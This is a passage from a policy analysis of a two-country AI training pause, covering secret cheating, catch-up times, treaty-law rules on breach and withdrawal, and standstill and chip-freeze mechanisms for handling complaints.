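A country that cheats might not catch up as quickly as this calculation assumes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that stops and a follower, six months behind, that secretly continues. At first the follower gets about 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would rely on its own research and need only 4.4 months.

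In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that began cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7. The visible gap between their AI models would be the same in each case, but the leader would have less time to respond if the cheating began later.

Gan also estimates how long both governments would find the pause worth the cost of monitoring. The estimate is about 19 months if the compliant country could restart training as soon as it detected cheating. It falls to about 15 months if restarting took one month, and to about 11 if it took two. A commission that delayed the restart would have a similar effect, so each month of hearings could shorten the pause by roughly four months.

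These results are illustrative and depend on invented values for what each government has at stake. The model may also overstate the harm from delay, because it treats even a temporary loss of the lead as decisive. In Gan's main example, the original leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first.

Delay could matter more if AI systems were speeding up AI research. In the same scenario, unrestrained development takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the second half of that progress happens in about the last three months. A 35-day procedure would take more than a third of those three months.

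Better training methods would shorten the time available too. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of capability fell by about two thirds a year. If that continued for two years of the pause, a model that took 29 days to train at the start would then take about three.

For a pause that began now, a delay of five or six days would probably do the leading state little harm, and a delay of five weeks would be uncomfortable but tolerable. The commission's deadlines should become shorter as chips and methods improve, so the parties could review them every six months.

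### What treaty law allows

If the pause were a treaty with no complaint procedure of its own, the accuser's rights would come mainly from Articles 60 and 65 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). China has joined the convention. The United States has not, but accepts much of it as customary law.

A material breach would let State A end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. Article 60, as reproduced by AALCO, an Asian-African legal organisation, defines such a breach as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". A secret training run far above the limit would surely qualify, but a late reply or a missing power log might not unless the agreement said it did.

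Under Article 65, State A would have to notify State B of its claim, the step it proposed to take and its reasons. If State B raised no objection within the notice period, normally at least three months, State A could take that step. If State B objected, as it almost certainly would, the two would have to seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.

In three months the largest cluster could do about 300 times the permitted training, so State A would have a good case for invoking the special urgency exception. But the convention does not say how short an urgent notice may be, and State B could still object.

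A government that responds to a suspected breach too early may also act unlawfully. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia on a joint dam project. Czechoslovakia had been building works to divert the Danube, but did not divert it until October. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's termination had been premature, because the breach came only with the diversion. On similar reasoning, State A could not resume training just because State B had built a suspicious cluster. It would have to wait until State B used the cluster, and might then have only seven hours before the run passed the limit.

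Article 60 leaves a treaty's own rules on breach intact, so the negotiators could write more suitable ones. They could list the triggers and set the notice period in days. They could also use partial suspension to let State A restart limited training while the rest of the pause continued.

A separate clause would probably let either side withdraw without alleging a breach. The MIRI drafts require 12 months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement because members would need time to respond if an outsider started building a frontier data centre, and the fastest anyone has built one is about four months. That reasoning does not apply well to a two-party pause, because a rival with idle chips could start training immediately.

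A long notice period could also encourage false accusations. If withdrawal took a year but a state could respond to a breach within days, a government that wanted to leave would have a reason to accuse the other side of cheating. The agreement could limit this by requiring a panel report before the accuser resumed training, unless the accused had refused to admit the panel.

### Holding the pause during a complaint

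The agreement could impose a standstill, a duty on both sides to keep to the pause while the panel considered the case. The standstill would need a fixed end date, because otherwise State B could keep State A paused by prolonging the hearing. With a good panel, 14 days might be enough. If State B refused entry or failed to produce the required records, the agreement could let State A resume training sooner.

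A standstill would restrain State A more reliably than it would restrain a State B that was cheating in secret, because both governments know about State A's training halls. State A would therefore want two further protections.

Within a day of the complaint, the panel could install temporary cameras at the suspected site's exits and meters on its power lines. These would make it harder to continue the run or remove equipment unnoticed, though they would not show what the chips had done earlier. The operators of a military site might accept them more readily than permanent inspectors, because the panel could remove them when the case closed.

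State B could also be required to switch off the suspected cluster during the inquiry, the precautionary shutdown that Baker and colleagues describe. They warn that this could be expensive, but the cost looks manageable for a single site unless hospitals or banks depend on it. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price they use in another calculation, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over 14 days. The accuser could promise to pay for the shutdown if the panel cleared the site.

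A freeze that prevented 90% of the daily loss would let State A wait ten times as long under the simple rule, or 250 days instead of 25 at *p* = 0.8. Inspectors would have to stay to check that the chips remained off. They should also seal any saved models so that State B could not move one to another cluster.

Someone would need the authority to order the freeze. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the training limit or the permitted size of unmonitored clusters when delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The parties could adapt this power to individual sites. But they would have to remove the veto that the draft gives each council member over the technical body's decisions, because State B could otherwise use it to cancel the freeze immediately.

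The draft also requires a state to halt and report any forbidden run it discovers. This duty could work well if a company had broken the limit without its government's knowledge, but it would do little if the government had ordered the run and denied that it existed.

It would be safer to make the freeze automatic once a complaint met a minimum standard of evidence, because even a quick court order takes time. In 2022 the International Court of Justice took 18 days from Ukraine's application to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. In that time, the largest cluster could do more than 60 times the permitted training. Russia ignored the order, and State B might also ignore an automatic freeze, but the panel would notice within hours if it could not confirm that the chips were off.

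A standstill could reward a state that cheats, because it can continue training while the honest side waits. In the Iran dispute, the uranium stockpile kept growing during years of talks. State A would be unwise to accept a standstill without a freeze or an end date, since it would have the same flaw.

With a 14-day limit and a freeze on the first day, a cheating state would gain much less. Its largest cluster would have completed about 3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run before it stopped. State A could use the 14 days to prepare its own chips and data, so that it could resume training immediately if the panel found a breach. It should tell State B about these preparations, because they could look like a breach if left unexplained.

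The objection is much stronger if State A knows that a secret run exists but cannot say where, or will not say because naming the location would expose its source. The panel would have no site to monitor and no chips to freeze. State A could ask State B to account for all its large clusters, but State B would leave out any it had not declared. A standstill would then restrain only State A, and the agreement might have to shorten it to the few days State B needed to reply.
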